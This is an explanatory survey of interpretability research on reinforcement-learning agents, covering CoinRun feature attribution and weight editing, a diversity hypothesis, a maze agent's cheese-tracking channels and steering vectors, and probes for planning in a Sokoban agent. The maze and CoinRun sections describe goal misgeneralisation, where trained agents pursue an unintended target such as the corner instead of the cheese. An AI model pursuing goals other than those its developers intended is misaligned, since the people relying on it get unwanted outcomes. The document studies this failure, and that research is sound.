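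### Generated images show only clouds of colour

Feature visualisation repeatedly changes an image $x$ to increase a chosen unit's activation $a_k$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_k(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. On the CoinRun network, unlike on image classifiers, this produced featureless clouds of colour for every layer but the first, which responds only to simple local patterns.

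Earlier attempts on Atari agents had mixed results. Such et al. generated images for networks that play Seaquest. One image for an output of Rainbow, an improved DQN, seemed to show the seabed and the submarine's location, but they could not make sense of the images for a plain DQN's Q-values. Both networks appeared to have edge detectors in their first layer.

The CoinRun team tried many ways of improving the images, but none noticeably improved the results. They shifted the image by random amounts between steps, penalised extreme colours, and looked for images whose activations resembled those of a real screen. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, added noise to its input, and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately misleading images.

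They think the method fails because CoinRun doesn't require much vision. The game contains only a handful of objects, so a filter can recognise a coin by a small arrangement of pixels. This shortcut works on every screen that can appear in the game, but many meaningless images also trigger the filter, and feature visualisation finds those. Blurring patches of an Atari screen has a similar weakness.

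### Real frames as examples

The simple alternative is to show the real frames that activate a unit most. Such and colleagues had already used this method to check a unit in a Seaquest agent that seemed to track the submarine. They found that it responded most strongly to image patches containing the submarine.

The CoinRun team looked for combinations of channels as well as single channels. They ran a few thousand frames through the network and put the activations of one layer into a large table $M$, with a row for each position on each frame and a column for each channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones,

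$$M \approx WH,$$

in which no entry may be negative. Each row of $H$ is a direction, meaning a recipe for mixing channels, and $W$ records how strongly each direction is present at each position. Because the entries can't be negative, one direction can't cancel another, and this often yields directions that correspond to separate things. For each direction, the team displayed the patches with the strongest responses and wrote a label by hand.

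In the third convolutional layer, the labels included a coin, a buzzsaw, a step, the left end of a platform and the corner of a box. Other labels were less clear, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Interpretable features were much harder to find in the other layers. The early layers seemed to contain mostly memorised colour patterns, and the later ones mixtures of several objects.

Even a clear label may hold in only one part of the screen. The coin direction also responded strongly to a white square in the top left corner, which indicates that the agent is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so the network can use the same direction for both purposes without confusing them. The team found this by displaying the strongest example for each position separately. A plain list of the strongest examples could easily have left it out.

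Real images also explain units in image classifiers better than generated ones do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. With real images as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Generated images helped less for all the classifiers tested. But when the two new images came from slightly less extreme activations, accuracy dropped sharply even with real examples. The CoinRun labels are also based on the strongest responses, so they may describe a channel's weaker responses poorly.

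### Dividing the value among hidden activations

To find out which of these detectors affect the value estimate, the team used integrated gradients, a method that divides an output among the numbers it was computed from. Researchers usually apply it to pixels, but the team applied it to the third convolutional layer, where many channels had a recognisable meaning. The result is like a heatmap that also shows what kind of object the network detected at each place.

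Let $A(x)$ be the activations of that layer for screen $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which computes the value from them, so $V(x) = F(A(x))$. A simple attribution would multiply each activation by the gradient of $F$ with respect to it, but this can be misleading when the activation's effect on the value levels off. Suppose the value increases by the same amount as an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. If the activation is 2, the gradient is 0, so the attribution is also 0, even though the activation has raised the value by 1.

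Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from zero up to the actual activations:

$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the correct answer, 1.

The attributions also add up to a meaningful total. Write $a$ for $A(x)$ and let $g(\alpha) = F(\alpha a)$ be the value at a point along the path. At the start $g(0) = F(0)$, and at the end $g(1) = V(x)$. By the chain rule,

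$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$V(x) - F(0) = \sum_i a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha,$$

and each term on the right is the attribution of one activation. In practice the team averaged the gradient at ten points, so the sum is only approximately exact.

$F(0)$ is the value the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. It was of the same order of magnitude as the average value in play, so it is a reasonable baseline. A positive attribution can be read as a sign that the agent's chances are better, and a negative one as a sign that they are worse.

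The team then applied matrix factorisation to the attributions instead of the activations. Attributions can be negative, so the team first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them in one table. The resulting directions were close to single channels, so the procedure mostly picked out the channels that matter for the value. It would leave out a channel that responds strongly to something irrelevant. The attributions were also concentrated in a few places. On one screen, ten combinations of position and direction accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution.

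### Failures and false alarms

The team built an interface that plays back an episode with the attributions drawn over the screen, using one colour for each direction. They used it to study some of the agent's rare failures and usually found an understandable cause. In one failure, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so for those frames it had no information about the buzzsaw, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared the agent could no longer avoid it.

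They also searched for moments when the outcome of an action differed sharply from what the value estimate implied. At one such moment, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step. The interface showed that the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin. If success were certain, this rise would correspond to the coin being 20 steps away instead of 51. At another moment, the value fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network had mistaken the agent, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

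These explanations are more specific than those based on Atari heatmaps because they identify the object the network mistakenly detected. They also suggest a simple test, which the team did not report. If the yellow-brown shape caused the first rise, repainting it should make the rise disappear. Such a test would be especially useful for the supposed buzzsaw, because on that frame most directions had large positive and negative attributions at once, and a substantial part of the total attribution lay outside the named directions. The team had no good explanation for this.

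### Why a buzzsaw can count as good news

Attributions were usually positive for coins and negative for enemies, as expected. On one screen, however, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it.

The team's best guess is that the network can't separate the effects of things that usually appear together. For example, every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same, so training does little to favor either option. In the second case the wall has a negative attribution, but that doesn't mean the agent treats walls as dangerous. For the same reason, a good set of weights in a Tetris formula can give holes a positive score.

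Ordinary CoinRun levels have the coin at the end, which also limits what a coin detector can show about the agent's aim. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained on these levels typically runs past a coin placed in the middle of a level and heads for the end.

### Editing the weights to blind the agent

The attributions concern only the value output. To test whether the detectors also affect how the agent plays, the team edited the network's weights so that the next layer could no longer use one of them.

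Let $v$ be the direction for buzzsaws. The edit uses the same projection as the ablation of a probe direction, here written as a matrix:

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

With three channels and $v = (0,1,0)$, it turns $(4,7,2)$ into $(4,0,2)$. The team built this operation permanently into the network. If $K$ holds the next layer's weights at one position of its filters, the layer computes $K^\top a$. Replacing $K$ with $PK$ makes it compute

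$$(PK)^\top a = K^\top P a,$$

which is what the original weights would give if the buzzsaw component were missing. Because the directions were nearly single channels, the edit amounts to setting one channel's outgoing weights to about zero.

The team made one network blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, then ran each on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure. The last row is for the original network in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

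| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited for buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and barely changed the rates of other failures. This selectivity is the strongest evidence in the study, because damage to a random part of the network would probably have made the agent worse at avoiding enemies too. The second edit was less selective, since it raised the rate of collisions with enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%. However, enemies can turn round, so some of these enemies may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted.

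The buzzsaw edit made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12.39, or 39% as much. Repeating the procedure increased this share to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. It has no connections that skip a layer, so the remaining information has to pass through other channels of the same layer, perhaps ones that mainly serve another purpose. The edit shows that the agent uses the channel labeled "buzzsaw detector", but that channel accounts for less than half of the network's buzzsaw detection.

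### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, but not what they look like or the rules of the game. The only layer with many interpretable features was the one that detects objects. The team suspected a connection and proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data are diverse enough at that level.

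The "only if" part rests on the claims that people can interpret a feature only when it is fairly general, and that a network need not learn general features if it can succeed by memorising. The "if" part is meant more loosely. Diversity pushes a network towards features that work in new situations, but those features also have to be useful for the task.

To test the idea, the team trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each size. Two researchers independently judged the eight features the interface displayed for each agent. They counted a feature as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its attributions made sense. The values in the table are averages over the two agents, and the interpretability scores are also averaged over the two researchers.

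| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so the differences in the second column come from how well they performed on new ones. The value estimate of an agent trained on only 100 levels rose smoothly throughout each level, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

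Interpretability clearly rises with the number of training levels, but the judgements are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, the first judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the second 8.75%. The team did not tell the judges how many levels each agent had trained on, but the judges could have inferred it from a smooth value curve. The team also ended the judging once the trend seemed clear, which may have exaggerated the trend. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

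The definition of "interpretable" is also a problem. The judges marked a feature down if the value depended on background objects, but an agent that memorises levels would be expected to use those objects, and a person could understand such a feature. For example, "this cloud appears 80 steps before the end of level 12" is a clear explanation. The experiment may therefore show mainly that agents trained on few levels rely on things that don't generalise, rather than that their features are impossible to understand.

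The failed attempts at feature visualisation also complicate the hypothesis. Randomly generated artwork made the images more diverse at a low level, but the visualisations did not improve. The team suggests that diversity may matter only relative to what the task requires. If an agent can still find a coin with a simple shortcut, varied artwork does not force it to learn more.

### Later evidence on diversity

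A literature search in December 2026 found no direct replication of the experiment on CoinRun or any other game. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) applied classifier heatmaps to five kinds of agent in randomly generated environments, but to study the effect of built-in curiosity rather than diversity.

The closest later test is *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026), which studied robot-control networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These networks learned from recorded demonstrations, not from rewards. One version was trained on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, and another on DROID, a much more varied collection of about 75,000 real-world episodes. Swann and colleagues called a feature general if it responded to the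 same kind of event, such as grasping an object, in many different episodes, and memorised if it was tied to a particular scene or episode.

About 2.6% of the features were general in the LIBERO version and 10.8% in the DROID version. This supports the idea that diversity produces general features, though the comparison isn't exact because Swann and colleagues trained a separate automatic classifier to sort each dataset's features, using 30 hand-labelled features for each. The share of features that people could interpret did not rise: it was 34 out of 40 for LIBERO and 31 out of 40 for DROID.

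These results don't contradict the CoinRun experiment, because Swann and colleagues counted a memorised feature as interpretable if a person could tell what it responded to. They do suggest that the hypothesis should treat generality and interpretability separately. Diversity seems to make features more general, but whether it also makes them more interpretable depends on whether the definition of interpretability includes generality. Some features that looked clear had weak or unpredictable effects when the researchers used them to steer the robot, so a clear feature doesn't necessarily control behaviour.

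Evidence from other kinds of network is also mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses about nine classifiers and found that those trained on 400 million images were no more interpretable than those trained on 1 million. That may be because a million photographs are already diverse enough. In CoinRun, too, the share of interpretable features stopped rising after 30,000 levels.

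*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) fits the hypothesis better. With limited data, image models learned to tell single concepts apart, but they represented those concepts as consistent directions in their activations only after training on many different combinations. Methods such as matrix factorisation and linear probes depend on these directions. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar effect in small language models. The researchers varied the number of examples, the vocabulary, the number of rules and how strongly particular words were tied to particular roles. They measured the result by intervening on the networks' activations rather than by asking people for their opinion.

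Researchers could do the same for agents. The weights of the CoinRun networks trained on different numbers of levels are public, so they could try to blind each network to buzzsaws and count its failures. They would have to test on the training levels, because the agents trained on 100 levels fail more than a third of new levels even without edits. If the hypothesis is right, the edits should become more selective as the number of training levels grows.

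## A maze-solving agent: finding the representation of a goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent in CoinRun may run past the coin but still clear the chasms and dodge the enemies on its way to the end of the level. If it fell into the lava instead, that would be a different problem, because its skills would have failed to carry over.

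Langosco and colleagues' maze game shows the failure more clearly. A mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a randomly generated maze and has to find a piece of cheese. They always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, then moved it. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within square regions of different sizes around the corner. With larger regions, the mouse found cheese elsewhere more often, but the corner kept influencing it until the region was quite large. This is surprising, because once the region is 5 by 5 squares, going to the corner doesn't earn the reward by itself. CoinRun needed much less variety, since placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

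Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. It compares two ways of accounting for a path $\tau$ that an agent took. The first assumes that the agent pursues some reward function $R$ and averages over the candidates, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages over policies in general, without assuming a goal. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it gets little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a probability of $e^{-14.1}$ under $p_{\text{agt}}$ and $e^{-30}$ under $p_{\text{dev}}$, so it met the definition. A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had probabilities of $e^{-72}$ and $e^{-69}$, so it did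 not. These sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, and the maze results are based only on where the mouse goes.

### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of the agent trained with the 5 by 5 region. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights, and takes a 64 by 64 pixel image of the maze as input.

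Mini and colleagues first studied the mouse's behaviour in mazes with the cheese outside the training region. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually share a stretch and then split at a square they call the decision square. In 5,239 runs through mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner.

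To predict the outcome of a run, they fitted a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + w_3 d_3),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The inputs are the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner ($d_1$), the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese ($d_2$), and the straight-line distance between those two places ($d_3$). All three weights came out negative, meaning that greater distances made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. The table shows how accurate the predictions were on held-out mazes.

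| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line to cheese | 81.7% |

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one it follows. But most of the predictive power comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. This result would also fit a single attraction to cheese that training had developed properly only near the corner.

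They also argue that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it. Their evidence is that the straight-line distance to the cheese matters even when the number of steps stays the same, whereas a mouse that only compared route lengths would ignore straight-line distance. But leaving this distance out lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. They repeated the regression on 13 networks from Langosco and colleagues, each trained with a different region size. The weight on straight-line distance was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one, while the weights on the other two distances were negative in all 13.

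### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and looked at how each channel changed. They saw activations that followed the cheese in 11 channels. One of these, channel 55, was positive where the cheese was and mostly negative elsewhere.

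They tested these channels with a form of activation patching that they call resampling. While the network processed one maze, they replaced the activations of all 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

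Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. We shouldn't expect 100% in the first condition, because the old and new locations may lie in the same direction, or the mouse may be heading for the corner either way. Moving the cheese in the image itself and counting the changed moves would have given an upper limit to compare the 40% with.

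A second experiment included a control with 11 other channels chosen at random. It measured the average change in action probabilities across every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, as predicted. But 70% of their effect remained when the cheese stayed in the same place, so these channels seem to carry other information too. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than their hypothesis implies. They suspect they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves. Averaging over all squares also hides large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

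### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If channel 55 marks the location of the cheese, writing a false location into it should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square of the maze, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but at other times the edit failed to redirect it. It was hardest to steer the mouse to squares far from the route between the bottom left and top right corners.

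To measure this, they took the direct route from the start to the target square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at step $i$. Taking the $t$-th root prevents long routes from scoring lower just because they have more steps. It also makes the score look more impressive than the behaviour. Suppose a route has four steps, and the mouse makes the right move with probability 0.9 at three of them but only 0.1 at the fork. The score is 0.52, although the mouse takes the whole route only 7% of the time.

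In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695. Both edits used strengths tuned for the best results. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. They are probably right, but the comparison alone doesn't establish this, because raising one value per channel only roughly reproduces the pattern of activations that real cheese produces in the 11 channels. One could record that pattern from a maze with cheese on the target square and patch it in when the network runs on the same maze without cheese. If the mouse still went to the target less often than with real cheese, other channels would have to carry the missing information.

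### Adding and subtracting activations from other runs

Mini and colleagues also changed the whole layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = g(\text{with cheese}) - g(\text{without cheese}).$$

They then subtracted this "cheese vector" from the layer's activations at every step of the run. At the starting square, this trivially reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change but the vector stays fixed, so the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to have this effect.

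In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, though not all, the mouse behaved just as it would have with no cheese present. The same vector worked in a different maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting it therefore seems to hide cheese at one location, whereas the weight edit in CoinRun made that agent partly blind to buzzsaws anywhere. Adding the vector may have had no effect because the network already detects the cheese.

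A second vector came from comparing a maze with a copy in which the mouse could get further into the top right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together produced both effects.

### From the cheese's location to the next move

The 11 channels follow the cheese even when it is far from the corner, so the network can probably detect it there, and the failure probably has another cause. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, looked for the failure closer to the output. It found that several channels in the last convolutional layer corresponded to directions. When the activations of channel 121 added up to more than 30, the mouse nearly always went up. Channel 73 similarly corresponded to going right.

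These channels almost always pointed to the cheese when it was in the training region, but they often pointed to the corner when it was elsewhere. At decision squares where channel 73 was high, the mouse went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was in that direction only 33% of the time. The later layers responded to the signal as they had in training, although it no longer reliably led to the cheese.

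The student then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel explains the misgeneralisation, because removing any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. How the network gets from a correct location to the wrong direction remains unexplained.

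Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the early layers of these maze networks by eye. The first layer responded to walls, paths and corners, and a layer in the next block responded to the area around the mouse. No channel in either layer responded to the cheese alone, so the cheese-tracking channels may appear only in later layers. They also tested whether the mouse treats the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. When they placed it in the corner with a straight path left to the cheese, it moved left with a probability below 10%, which counts against the idea. Like their other examples, this test used a single maze.

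A newly trained agent offers a way to trace the cheese back to the weights. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, replaced the usual nonlinear step in a convolutional layer with the product of two filters. For a patch of input $x$, the output in any chosen direction can then be written exactly as

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(f_i \cdot x)^2,$$

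where each $f_i$ is a filter and $\lambda_i$ gives its importance and sign. The agent learned mazes about as well as an ordinary network. Oozeer and colleagues trained a probe to detect cheese at one particular square, took the main direction in its weights, and computed which filters in the preceding layer write to that direction. The top positive filter responded most to the cheese but also to other patterns, and the top negative one cancelled much of the response to those patterns.

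The probe scored close to 100% at most layers, but it scored 99.88% at the first, so a probe on the raw pixels would probably do as well. Oozeer and colleagues also found that two filters per output channel were enough for the agent to solve mazes at full speed, but this result is about maze-solving in general. They did not test whether removing the two cheese filters makes the mouse miss the cheese. None of these studies looked for representations of the mouse's moves beyond the next one, so they can't show whether it plans its route.

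### Agents with several targets

A game with one kind of target may lead a network to dedicate channels to it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, describes an agent that plays the maze game Heist. The player must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

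In this network's later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to every target at different strengths, and none was specific to the blue or green key. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made the agent go for the green key in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key in 52%. In an earlier layer, however, adding 0.3 made it go for the red key in 75% of runs. No rule predicts which offset leads to which key, so the offsets are more useful for switching the agent's target than for explaining how it selects one. According to the summary, such edits also push the network outside its normal range.

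Setting the activations to zero in parts of the maze was a more natural edit, because the network often produces zeros by itself. The agent then avoided those parts in every test, whichever object they contained. Sparse autoencoders did not split the shared channels into separate features for each target.

*Searching for Goals* describes a similar search that failed, in a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes predicted the agent's likely subgoals accurately, but so did baseline probes on the raw observations, and steering with the probes' directions did not change what the agent pursued. The paper also retrained copies of the agent with other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 0.01% and 1% of the weights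 was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. However, this method installs a new behaviour rather than locating a goal that the agent already had.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as a representation of a goal. Their experiments support the narrower claim that this network represents the location of the cheese and uses that representation to choose moves, and that editing the representation can redirect the mouse. A sceptic could argue that the channels are part of sensing, so editing channel 55 only gives the later layers false information about where the cheese is. The attraction to cheese would then lie in the later weights that turn this location into movement, which nobody has yet traced. Alternatively, in a network this simple, a goal may be nothing more than channels that track the cheese's location together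 with the layers that move the mouse towards it. An edit that left the location channels unchanged but made the mouse avoid the cheese would help to separate the two parts.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any experiment can settle such questions. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later. They argue that neither behaviour nor probes can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every description of a goal can be made more specific, and that saying an agent has a goal only means that a certain model fits it well.

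Experiments can at least rule out some descriptions of an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so "yellow object" describes its target better than "line" does.

A description of a goal can also be useful without being the only correct one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

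$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B).$$

For 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required such consistent preferences. Shape generally mattered more than colour to this agent, whereas the agent with the yellow line favoured colour over shape, so one agent's preference doesn't reliably predict another's.

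Agents trained on a second object also kept some of their preference for the first object's features. This fits a guess in the student project that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then partly learned to go to the cheese, and never lost the earlier habit. Brown and Young didn't examine their networks' activations, so it is unknown whether anything inside the agents corresponds to the scores.

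## Sokoban: reading an agent's plan with probes

The maze studies did not settle whether the mouse plans its route. Researchers have looked for planned routes in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. Research levels usually have an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets.

The player can push a box but not pull it, and can't push two boxes at once. To move a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left. A box in a corner is therefore stuck for good, and a box against a wall can only move along that wall. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs into the consequences.

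The rewards also give an agent an incentive to hurry. In the version Bush and colleagues used, the agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level, and loses 0.01 per move. With their discount factor of 0.97, a bonus of 10 that is 30 moves away counts for only about 4. Pushing the nearest box onto a target earns a point immediately, but that box may then block the only way to another.

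### An agent with a memory shaped like the board

The agent comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). It is a recurrent actor-critic network, so its memory carries activations from one move to the next. The memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 activations per square, one per channel. The layers are convolutional, so each update of a square uses activations from that square and its neighbours. An extra connection feeds back the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board, which lets some information travel faster.

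For every move, the network runs through its three layers three times. If $i_t$ is the encoded board, $s_{t-1}$ the memory left over from the previous move, and $f$ one pass through the layers, the new memory is

$$s_t = f(i_t, f(i_t, f(i_t, s_{t-1}))).$$

Each pass is one "tick". The design contains no model of the game and no search procedure.

Guez and colleagues asked whether the agent behaves like a planner, regardless of its internal mechanism. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better with more time to compute. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and three networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved between 56% and 84%. The agent also did well on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four.

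To test the effect of extra computation time, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the agent gained extra ticks but no new information. On a harder set of levels, its success rate rose by about 5%. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra moves, which they call thinking steps. The levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. On these levels, the agent without thinking steps typically pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early. But on one level, the agent succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more.

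### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to its starting square without touching a box. Every move reduces the agent's reward, so training should have removed this habit unless it was useful. They suspected the loops gave the agent more time to compute.

They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five moves, when a mistake does the most damage. Making the agent stand still for six moves at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. In another test, they made the agent stand still just before a loop, for as many moves as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after the loop for at least 30 moves. The loops had evidently helped by giving the agent more time, which standing still also provided.

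They then trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time they spent on both stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that most of the loops serve a purpose. However, the agent doesn't seem to represent that it is pacing. A probe for this scored only 31%, compared with 13% for a probe that always predicts "yes".

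### Why behaviour leaves the question open

An agent that makes better decisions with more computation may not be planning. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, the team's online summary of the work, asked whether the extra ticks might act like extra layers in a network, extracting more complex features from the current board. For example, the agent might have learned to recognise many dangerous arrangements of boxes and walls, and need more ticks to recognise larger ones. It would then pace, avoid traps and benefit from thinking steps without representing any future moves.

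Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network. By their definition, a plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it

- forms plans,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- is influenced by them when it acts.

They used probes to look for plans, looked for signs of evaluation in how the decoded plans changed from tick to tick, and edited the plans to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. Their agent had the same design as Guez and colleagues' agent but less training, and it solved 97.3% of new levels.

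### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with a grid-shaped memory would store its plan on the grid. They defined two concepts that give every square one of five labels, which are four directions and "never":

- the agent's approach direction, which is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square;
- the box push direction, which is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

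In this small example, P is the player, B is the box and T is the target. The player moves right, right, down, right and up. The first two moves push the box right, and the last pushes it up onto the target. In the two grids of labels, a dot means "never".

```
board          agent enters from            box leaves towards
.  .  .  T     .   .      .      .          .   .      .      .
P  B  .  .     .   left   left   below      .   right  right  up
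.  .  .  .     .   .      above  left       .   .      .      .
```

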